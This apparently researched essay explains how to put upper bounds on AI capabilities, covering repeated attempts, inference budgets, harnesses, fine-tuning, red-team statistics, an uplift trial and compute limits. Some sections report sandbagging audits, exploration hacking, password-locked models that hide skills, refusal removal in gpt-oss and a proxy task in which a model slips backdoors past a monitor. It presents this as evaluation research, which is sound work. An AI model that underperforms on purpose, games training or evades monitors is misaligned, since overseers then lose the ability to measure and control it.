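The mathematics of separate attempts is simple. If each one succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a reliable checker recognises success, then k attempts produce at least one success with probability

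1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, this probability is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A model that fails 98% of the time will therefore probably succeed at least once for someone who can make 100 attempts. Even a model that fails every test may succeed with more attempts. For example, a model with a success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of failing 100 tests in a row, but an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

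Testers usually report this probability as pass@k. If they have run N attempts, they can estimate it by asking what share of all possible groups of k runs contains at least one success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the formula, where c is the number of successes and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k).

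With two successes in ten runs, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The formula requires k to be no larger than N, so it cannot estimate pass@100 from ten runs. Pass@k describes repeated runs of one model used in one way, and according to the paper it "neither predicts nor bounds" what the model could do after further training.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the simple formula too optimistic when p is an average. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a software-repair benchmark. The model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. If the success rate were 15.9% on every task, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so the model evidently had a fair chance on some tasks and almost none on others.

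*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the pattern. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Averaged over a set of problems, the failure rate often shrinks more slowly, as a power of k, because the hardest problems account for most of the remaining failures. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this by averaging (1 − p)^k over the distribution of p, the chance that a single attempt solves a given problem. If the density of problems with very small p is proportional to p^(α − 1), the share still unsolved after many attempts is proportional to k^(−α). With α = 0.5, a model that leaves 40% of problems unsolved after 100 attempts would leave 20% after 400 and 4% after 10,000. The power law depends on there being enough very hard problems. When researchers repeatedly tried to get forbidden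 answers from one version of Llama 3 8B, there were not enough, and the power law did not hold.

Using the true average success rate in the formula is safe for an upper bound because it can only overstate the result, as long as the attempts at each task are independent and use the same method. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on 10% of tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 2%, so the formula gives 87% of tasks solved after 100 attempts at each, but the model will solve only 10%.

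That protection disappears when the model learns from its failures. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers repeatedly within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, later submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right. But on three of the five tests, between 92% and 100% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, even though it had tokens left. Such failures are correlated, so a hundred more submissions in the same run would have added little.

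### Weak checkers

Repeated attempts help only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p and wrong but accepted by the checker with probability f. A user who stops at the first accepted answer will have a correct one with probability at most

p / (p + f),

however many attempts the user makes. With p = 0.02 and f = 0.005, the limit is 80%. If f is also 0.02, it is 50%.

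In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on programming problems. They generated at least 200 solutions per problem on one benchmark, kept those that passed the benchmark's original short list of tests, and ran them through a much longer list. Weaker models had more solutions that passed the short list but failed the longer one. Some of these models could not have matched the accuracy of GPT-4o's first attempt even with unlimited attempts. When they set a penalty for each wrong solution that passed the short list, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

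This limit depends on the checker, so it belongs in a bound only if the intended users have no better checker. Someone attacking a computer system can test each exploit on a copy of the target, whereas a person following instructions for a chemical synthesis may need weeks and expensive materials to find out that one step was wrong. The same model with the same p is therefore more dangerous when used for the computer attack.

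Test scores can overstate how well a model would do for a user who has no reliable way to check its answers. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had received no feedback. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most tests, especially on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

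### Success against inference budget

Instead of relying on formulas, evaluators can raise the inference budget and measure how the score changes. Until late 2025 this seldom seemed worth the money, because most models stopped making progress early. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that this had changed. AISI and the security company Irregular had tested models on private hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 steps per attempt. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

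In these tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. If a model solves 30% of tasks with 10 million tokens and each doubling adds 5 points, it should solve 50% with 160 million. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so the $20,000 in the first section's example claim would pay for about 2,000 attempts. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $10 an attempt and a 2% success rate, one success costs $500, which an estimator can compare with an attacker's budget.

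AISI also found this pattern on two simulated networks that require long chains of steps. Increasing the tokens used from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no technical sophistication. An allowance for inference compute therefore has to cover novices with money as well as experts.

The gains are uneven elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues, mostly at AISI, gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far larger budgets than usual on five public tests. The models could also summarise earlier work to save space and submit new answers.

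| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

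The gains on the first two tests varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%, and the table shows only the gains beyond 10 million. On HealthBench, more tokens hardly helped even from a very low start. AISI suspects that compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

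How users divide the compute matters too. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones at the same total cost, counting the ten as a success if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam the success rate rose from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts. A tester who tries only one way of dividing the compute can substantially underestimate what the system can do with it.

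If performance is still rising at the largest tested budget, the result is a lower bound. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The researchers deliberately used three simple techniques, and they describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what more inference compute can do. Even if performance levels off, that shows only that more tokens no longer help with the scaffold tested.

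### One model on two harnesses

The scaffold, or harness, can make a large difference to a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's organisers published two scores for it, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another at a similar cost.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long conversations instead of losing them. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons, so the fair comparison is within each row of this table:

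| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the better harness and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The better harness also cost less, at about $19,000 for the run that scored 99.9%, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run that scored 62.7%. A tester who varied only the reasoning effort on the Standard harness would have seen a best score of 62.7%, with no sign that Astra could score higher.

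OpenAI had described the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but it uses these settings in its own products, and ARC Prize's later figures for Astra confirm that they matter. An estimator who had taken 13.3% as Sol's ceiling would have been too low by a factor of nearly three.

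Mixing harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports compared Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness with Astra's 99.9% on a different one. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol and is the comparison to use in a trend.

### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Users who have a model's weights can also fine-tune it. *The Elicitation Game* used models trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, and compared methods for recovering the skill without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few solved examples, or writing the start of its answer, worked moderately well.

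*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes experiments that trained only a few randomly chosen parameters of a model to test how much fine-tuning it takes to bring out a skill. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap between the base model's performance and that of a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The relation between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped curve across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

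One hundred 16-bit parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text, which is too little to contain the knowledge needed for most skills. So if changing only 100 parameters makes a model good at a task, most of the skill must already have been in the other parameters. A model that improves only when a large share of its parameters can change is probably learning something new.

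*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring the same distinction in bits. As the model works through the training examples, it predicts each one before learning from it, and a less expected example costs more bits to encode. The excess description length is

total cost while learning − cost of the same examples under the final model.

If encoding 100 examples takes 300 bits while the model is learning and would take 280 bits with the finished model, training has added about 20 bits of usable information to the model. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has a skill, a few bits from a single example can often bring out a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new skill takes far more bits.

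Eliciting an existing skill and teaching a new one call for different allowances. Limited compute won't stop someone from eliciting an existing skill, because even the two researchers with $20,000 could afford far more fine-tuning than these experiments needed. Teaching a new skill takes data and compute, so a limit on either can support a bound. Before relying on such a limit, an estimator needs evidence that the model lacks the skill.

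*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a test that could help show whether a model already had a behaviour before fine-tuning. The test fine-tunes the model on examples of the behaviour for 100 steps, once with a small random share of the parameters and once with all of them, and divides the first result by the second. If the ratio is higher than in comparison models known not to have the behaviour, the model probably had it already. A low ratio would be weaker evidence that the behaviour was absent, since a model could have a skill in a form that training a random subset of parameters does not easily bring out.

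### Whether anyone can bound a current system

Some researchers doubt that anyone can put an upper bound on what today's systems can do. Their example is the claim that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the compute used for pre-training, could get today's best models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks. Most people who follow the field would call this false, but showing it would require an enormous effort to elicit one model's capabilities by many different methods.

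Nobody makes that effort, because developers replace a base model after a little under a year and its leading post-trained version after a few months. Once a better or cheaper model is available, people have little reason to keep working with the old one. The tasks change too, from conversation in 2023 and 2024 to programming agents in 2025 and 2026. On this account, the last models that people explored thoroughly were BERT, a text model from 2018, and ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, both of which thousands of researchers worked with for years. If developers stopped training new models, people would return to the existing ones and might discover much more that they can do.

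The argument is sound within its scope, but its example assumes a very large budget. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the pre-training compute is 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a sizeable model from scratch. With that much compute and four years, the team could teach the model new skills as well as elicit existing ones. A bound on what a small group could do with three months and $20,000 does not have to account for what that team could achieve.

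One reply is to extrapolate from trends. If performance has risen steadily as models and methods improved, the trend should indicate roughly how much further work could add. Supporters of this approach guess that very heavy spending on inference would be worth six to twelve months of ordinary progress. AISI's results allow a rough check, because they measure the length of hacking task, in hours of a skilled human's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. At the current frontier, this length rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the length doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, a sevenfold rise takes about 13 months, slightly more than the top of the guess, even though the larger budget cost only tens of dollars.

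The trend also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found it about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a doubling takes 4.7 months at the lower budget, it takes about 2.9 months at the higher one, which is a 17-fold increase over a year instead of a sixfold one. Such trends also come from testing successive models, each soon after its release, so they don't show how far one model can improve over several years. To measure that, researchers would have to keep retesting old models with new methods, which they seldom do.

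Developers use reinforcement learning to train models intensively on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming and mathematics. This training probably brings out most of what the models can do on those tasks with a similar inference budget. Models may do worse on messier tasks, where success is hard to measure, because developers have put less work into them. A cautious estimator can therefore assume that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on messy tasks as it does on the trained ones.

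ARC-AGI-3 is a partial test of this assumption. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI, but at first it did very badly at the benchmark's simple games. An estimator who judged it by its mathematics would have suspected that the harness was holding it back and set a much higher bound for the games. Its later score of 38.3% would have justified the higher bound.

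The assumption is harder to apply as a general method. The estimator needs a way to judge when a messy task is as hard as a programming task, and the usual measure, the time a skilled human would need, is imperfect. The hacking results show that performance can keep rising with inference compute even on tasks with a clear check for success, so the estimator has to measure the reference score with a compute budget at least as large as the users'. A model could also be better at some untrained skill, such as recalling obscure facts, than its programming would suggest. And as models approach perfect scores on the tasks they train on, the assumption yields an uninformative bound of nearly 100% on everything else.

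## Testing a system directly for the most it can do

Estimators with access to a system can test it instead of inferring its scores from other models. Testers' failure to get the system to do a task supports an upper bound only if nobody covered by the claim would have done better, and most of the effort goes into making that plausible.

### From a harm to a test

Redwood Research divides the work into four steps. Testers choose a number that measures the harm, then build a proxy task that resembles the harmful task or contains easier parts of it. They elicit the best performance they can on the proxy and extrapolate from it to the real harm. In one example, the harm is an AI programmer hiding backdoors (secret ways into a program) in its employer's code, measured by how many it inserts. The proxy is a set of programming problems in which a model tries to get a backdoor past a monitor. A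 red team prompts the model to attack as well as possible, and researchers use the results to make a conservative estimate for real use.

Extrapolation is safest when the proxy is clearly easier than the real task, because a system that fails the easier task will presumably fail the harder one. Success on the proxy is much weaker evidence that the system can do the real task. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy on biological weapons, which specifies a user with only introductory biology experience. The developer plans to start with public benchmarks, then compare the model's answers with experts', and perhaps run safe laboratory experiments in which people work with and without the model. Each stage is more expensive than the last but requires less extrapolation.

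### Standing in for the strongest user

In elicitation, as Redwood Research describes it, the developer can't test the real attackers, so it uses testers meant to be at least as dangerous. The bound holds only if they are, which the developer checks by comparing the two groups' labour, skill and money. The claim in the first section covered two experienced security researchers who work for three months and spend $20,000. That is about 26 person-weeks. A developer with two weeks left before a release would need 13 equally skilled people to match that labour, and even they might fall short, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

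Published results often omit the information needed for this comparison. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, observes that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

The substitution also assumes that conditions stay fixed. If somebody publishes a better scaffold a month after the test, attackers can use it and the testers' result no longer covers them. A developer that keeps the weights private can repeat the test at intervals, and can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the result rises. Its testers can keep up with small groups of attackers because they read the same publications.

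Releasing the weights removes that remedy, because the developer can't recall the copies. The original bound then has to cover every method anyone will find while the claim is in force, so the estimator has to forecast future methods and add an allowance for them to the test result, like those in the previous section. Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same effect, so a bound that relies on repeated tests also relies on the developer's security.

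### What repeated failure rules out

Suppose the testers make n attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. No success in 60 attempts leaves a limit of about 5%. Drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If the 60 attempts were 20 at each of three kinds of task, the limit for any one kind, calculated exactly, is about 14%.

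A limit per attempt can look reassuring and still allow a patient attacker to succeed. If p is at the limit, someone who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Failed attempts by testers | Limit on success per attempt | Limit for a user with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 44% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

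If the testers and the attacker make equally many attempts, k = n and the limit is 95%, so a test with no successes rules out almost nothing about that attacker. To bring the limit down to 10%, the testers need about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker. At $10 an attempt, the two researchers' $20,000 would pay for 2,000 attempts at a hacking task. The testers would then need about 57,000 attempts, which would cost $570,000.

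These figures assume that the attacker can recognise success and that the attempts are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that test prompts usually come from a small number of templates, and prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 60 prompts from six templates and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 60 prompts count as about 32, and the limit rises from 5% to 9%. Kaur treats this as a first approximation.

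Expert testing reduces the number of trials much further. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. For another trial, a different tester has to start afresh. By the formula above, one failed trial shows only that trials of this kind succeed less than 95% of the time.

Kaur shows, however, that a single failure by skilled testers can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the testers know how good their method is. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and appears to succeed 10% of the time against acceptable ones. Failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model (90% against 10%). If the model was equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable beforehand, one failed campaign lowers the probability that it is dangerous to 10%, and a second independent one lowers it to about 1%. If the campaign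 instead appears to succeed against 85% of acceptable models, failure is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model and is weak evidence.

The testers can measure the 90% by testing a model known to have the dangerous ability, called a positive control. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. A reader of a developer's report should look for that number before giving weight to a result that shows no dangerous ability.

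None of these calculations covers prompts, tools or tasks of a different kind from those tested. For example, thousands more attempts with GPT-4 Turbo's first scaffold would not have revealed what the model could do with Project Naptime's scaffold. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The equivalent question for an AI system is how thoroughly the testers tried to elicit its capabilities.

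*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than only counting how many do. It then fits a distribution to the highest of these probabilities to forecast the behaviour across far more queries than anyone could test. The forecast still depends on later queries resembling the tested ones.

### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

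Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker they had in mind as someone who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a model of this quality from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, which few attackers could match.

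The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering scores on general tests such as GPQA. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and a mixture of public, in-house and synthetic data. They trained a second version on 264 hacking puzzles, with a command line and a browser. For the final test, they held back a set of professional-level puzzles and five simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps.

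The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3. Taking the most common of many answers did not improve the results.

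The hacking version scored slightly higher than the original on professional puzzles, though the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored below o3. Neither the gpt-oss models nor o3 completed any of the five networks without hints. Three other elicitation methods added at most four points each. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the curve of success against attempts that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker with a private copy of the target could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

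OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The testers' skill and budget make this one of the better-supported bounds for an open model, at least against the attacker they specified. It is weaker as a bound on what the model could ever do. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because they used small datasets and simple scaffolds and did no further pre-training, which could have restored biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

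The hacking result is the less reliable of the two. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and a better scaffold can often help with those. The test also covered only five networks. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the success rate after no successes in five would be 45%. The biology result depends on OpenAI's judgment of o3, so if that was too lenient, its judgment of gpt-oss was too.

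### Checking elicitation on models with a hidden skill

The gpt-oss study assumed that fine-tuning brings out what a model can do. Researchers can check such an assumption only if they already know what the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) arranged this by training models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password measures the hidden skill. Testers then try to get the model to reach that score without the password.

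The models had hidden skills in programming, mathematics, critiquing faulty code and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on some topics usually recovered performance on others too, even when each topic had its own password.

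Results were worse when the examples came from a weaker model. The locked model then outperformed the weaker model but stayed below its own hidden level, however many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens one of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples written by an earlier Claude. If a model is more capable than anyone who can write examples for it, fine-tuning on examples may leave part of its ability hidden.

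Reinforcement learning needs no examples, only a way to recognise good answers. It recovered most of the skill in programming and code criticism but did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward. If performance stays flat during reinforcement learning, the model may therefore lack the skill, or training may have failed to bring it out.

These locks may also be easier to undo than natural ones. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it afterwards. Later experiments in *The Elicitation Game* also found fine-tuning to be the most reliable method. Neither study bounds what tools or extensive new training could add, because the password reveals only a skill that the model already has.

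### Sandbagging

If a model sandbags, its success rate is lower in the test than in real use. The 3/n rule then limits only the success rate in the test, and more attempts tighten that limit without correcting for the sandbagging. A positive control is also misleading if the reference model performs at full ability and the tested model does not.

Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, can be hard to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly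 flagged all three harmless models.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. This time it classified two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test exposed the sandbagging model the team had missed before. The same method would have exposed the other sandbagging model, but the team ran out of time to apply it to tasks that involve tools. A harmless model also improved by 10 points after such training, so the team still suspected it.

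That false alarm matters much less for setting an upper bound than for detecting sandbagging. If the claim covers users who can fine-tune the model, the estimator can use the score after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised one sandbagging model's score on a hacking test by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. The fine-tuned score was higher than necessary, which is the safe direction of error for an upper bound. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend that, for now, developers fine-tune models on the tested task instead of relying on detection.

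This is promising, but the evidence is limited. The method worked on both sandbagging models in the final game, which gives a 95% upper limit of 78% on its failure rate. Both models came from one base model, and people had trained them to underperform. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might be easier to catch, because it has to reason about what it is doing, or harder, because it might resist the training meant to bring out its abilities.

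The choice of training examples also matters, because in the audit, training a model on tasks it performed honestly did not reliably restore its performance on the others. Redwood Research warns that splitting the tasks at random doesn't solve this when there are few of them. If testers train a model on five dangerous tasks and measure it on five others, the training may not include the one task on which the model holds back.

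Reinforcement learning adds the risk of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids good strategies during training so that training never rewards them. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models built to do this, which monitoring detected. The paper concludes that simple forms are detectable, which leaves open whether subtler forms are too.

Curves of score against compute can provide further evidence. Redwood Research suggests that a sandbagging model would have trouble keeping its scores on the expected trend. A model that does far worse on one dangerous skill than expected from its compute and other scores therefore deserves another round of elicitation. This check works only where the trend is regular, and specialised skills often have no clear trend.

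### Novices in a laboratory

Tests of a model alone are only a proxy for what people can do with its help, which a randomised trial can measure directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had ordinary internet access, and the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

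The trial's main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that AI had no effect. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

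Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a gain of about 2.6 times, and the upper bound is the top of that range. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25. Both rates were much too high, but their ratio falls within the interval.

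Four of the 77 people in the trial succeeded, which puts a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 11.5% on the success rate for similar novices with the same models, time and help. At that limit, if ten such people worked separately, there would still be a 71% chance that at least one would complete the central tasks. However, the trial was easier than a real project because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

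These participants may be poor stand-ins for the strongest expected user. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavier use alone might not have helped, since people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to compare. More skilled prompting or software built around the models might have helped. Hong and colleagues say that their results may be unsuitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", which the gpt-oss study set out to measure. Their bound of 2.6 applies to novices using the general-purpose models of mid-2025, and a claim about trained biologists or later systems needs a new trial or a large allowance for the difference.

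## What deployment data can rule out

Once a system is in use, the number of chips that run it limits how much work it can do in a day. This limit follows from arithmetic and is fairly firm, but it doesn't show how difficult that work can be. The system's record of use gives some evidence about difficulty, because if nobody has used it for some valuable task, it may be unable to do that task. This evidence is much weaker than the limit from chips.

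### From chips to working days

At about 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token, whether in the prompt or in the answer, a fleet of chips can process at most

tokens per day = chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400 / (2 × active parameters).

A fleet of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day at 30% utilisation. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the fleet can process at most about 13 trillion tokens a day. If the model needs a million tokens to do what a person does in an hour, the fleet can do at most about 13 million hours of work a day, or about 1.6 million eight-hour workdays.

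Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes a range of utilisation rates for inference, and the top of that range, 30%, is a reasonable choice for an upper bound. Its figure of a million tokens per hour of work is too high for an upper bound, because using fewer tokens per hour would yield more work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and at 100,000 the same fleet does 16 million days of work. Epoch AI also considers basing the estimate on the number of tokens a person thinks in a day. At 380 words a minute, that is about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would raise the estimate to 54 million days of work.

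Epoch AI applied this reasoning to OpenAI in 2025. It estimated that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100s for inference, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day, and that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Those figures give 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures gave a similar total. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens each, and other companies' software added a quarter as many, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get a central estimate of 19 trillion tokens, which it converted into about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

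Most of the width of that interval comes from the conversion into human work. Dividing the compute by a common guess at the processing power of a human brain (10^15 FLOP per second) instead gives only about 100,000 workers. An estimator can avoid this uncertainty by stating the bound in tokens and converting it only for tasks where the model's token use has been measured.

### Memory limits

Real fleets fall short of the FLOP ceiling, often because the chips are idle while they load the model's weights from memory. The chips also have to read stored results for everything earlier in the conversation. They can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but they repeat these reads for every token of the answer.

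Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GB200 chips. At half a byte per parameter, the weights occupy 500 gigabytes. The rack reads 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds, and each user with an 8,000-token prompt adds about 0.0005 milliseconds. With 100 users, the rack generates 100 tokens every 0.92 milliseconds, or about 109,000 a second. With 870 users, it generates about 670,000 a second, because all the users share each reading of the weights. Beyond 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users no longer increases the number of tokens generated per second.

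These are theoretical speeds. When Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 measured runs of a model with the same architecture, the best fit was 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed. After applying this correction and allowing for providers' methods of speeding up inference, it estimated that one rack produces 400,000 output tokens a second. The FLOP formula at full utilisation gives 11 million. Most of the difference comes from prompts, since the rack also processes eight prompt tokens for every token it writes. In total it handles 3.6 million tokens a second, about a third of the ceiling. A bound stated in tokens should therefore specify whether it includes prompts.

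Longer prompts reduce output much further. They take up more memory and add arithmetic that the 2-FLOP rule leaves out, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could have generated 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, need long prompts, and Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that agents' work now dominates commercial inference.

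Measured speeds can be lower still. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports 255 tokens a second from a B200 chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6 is about 5,600 tokens a second per chip. The DeepSeek model is larger, and each user received tokens about twice as fast as in Epoch AI's estimate. Both differences reduce a chip's total output.

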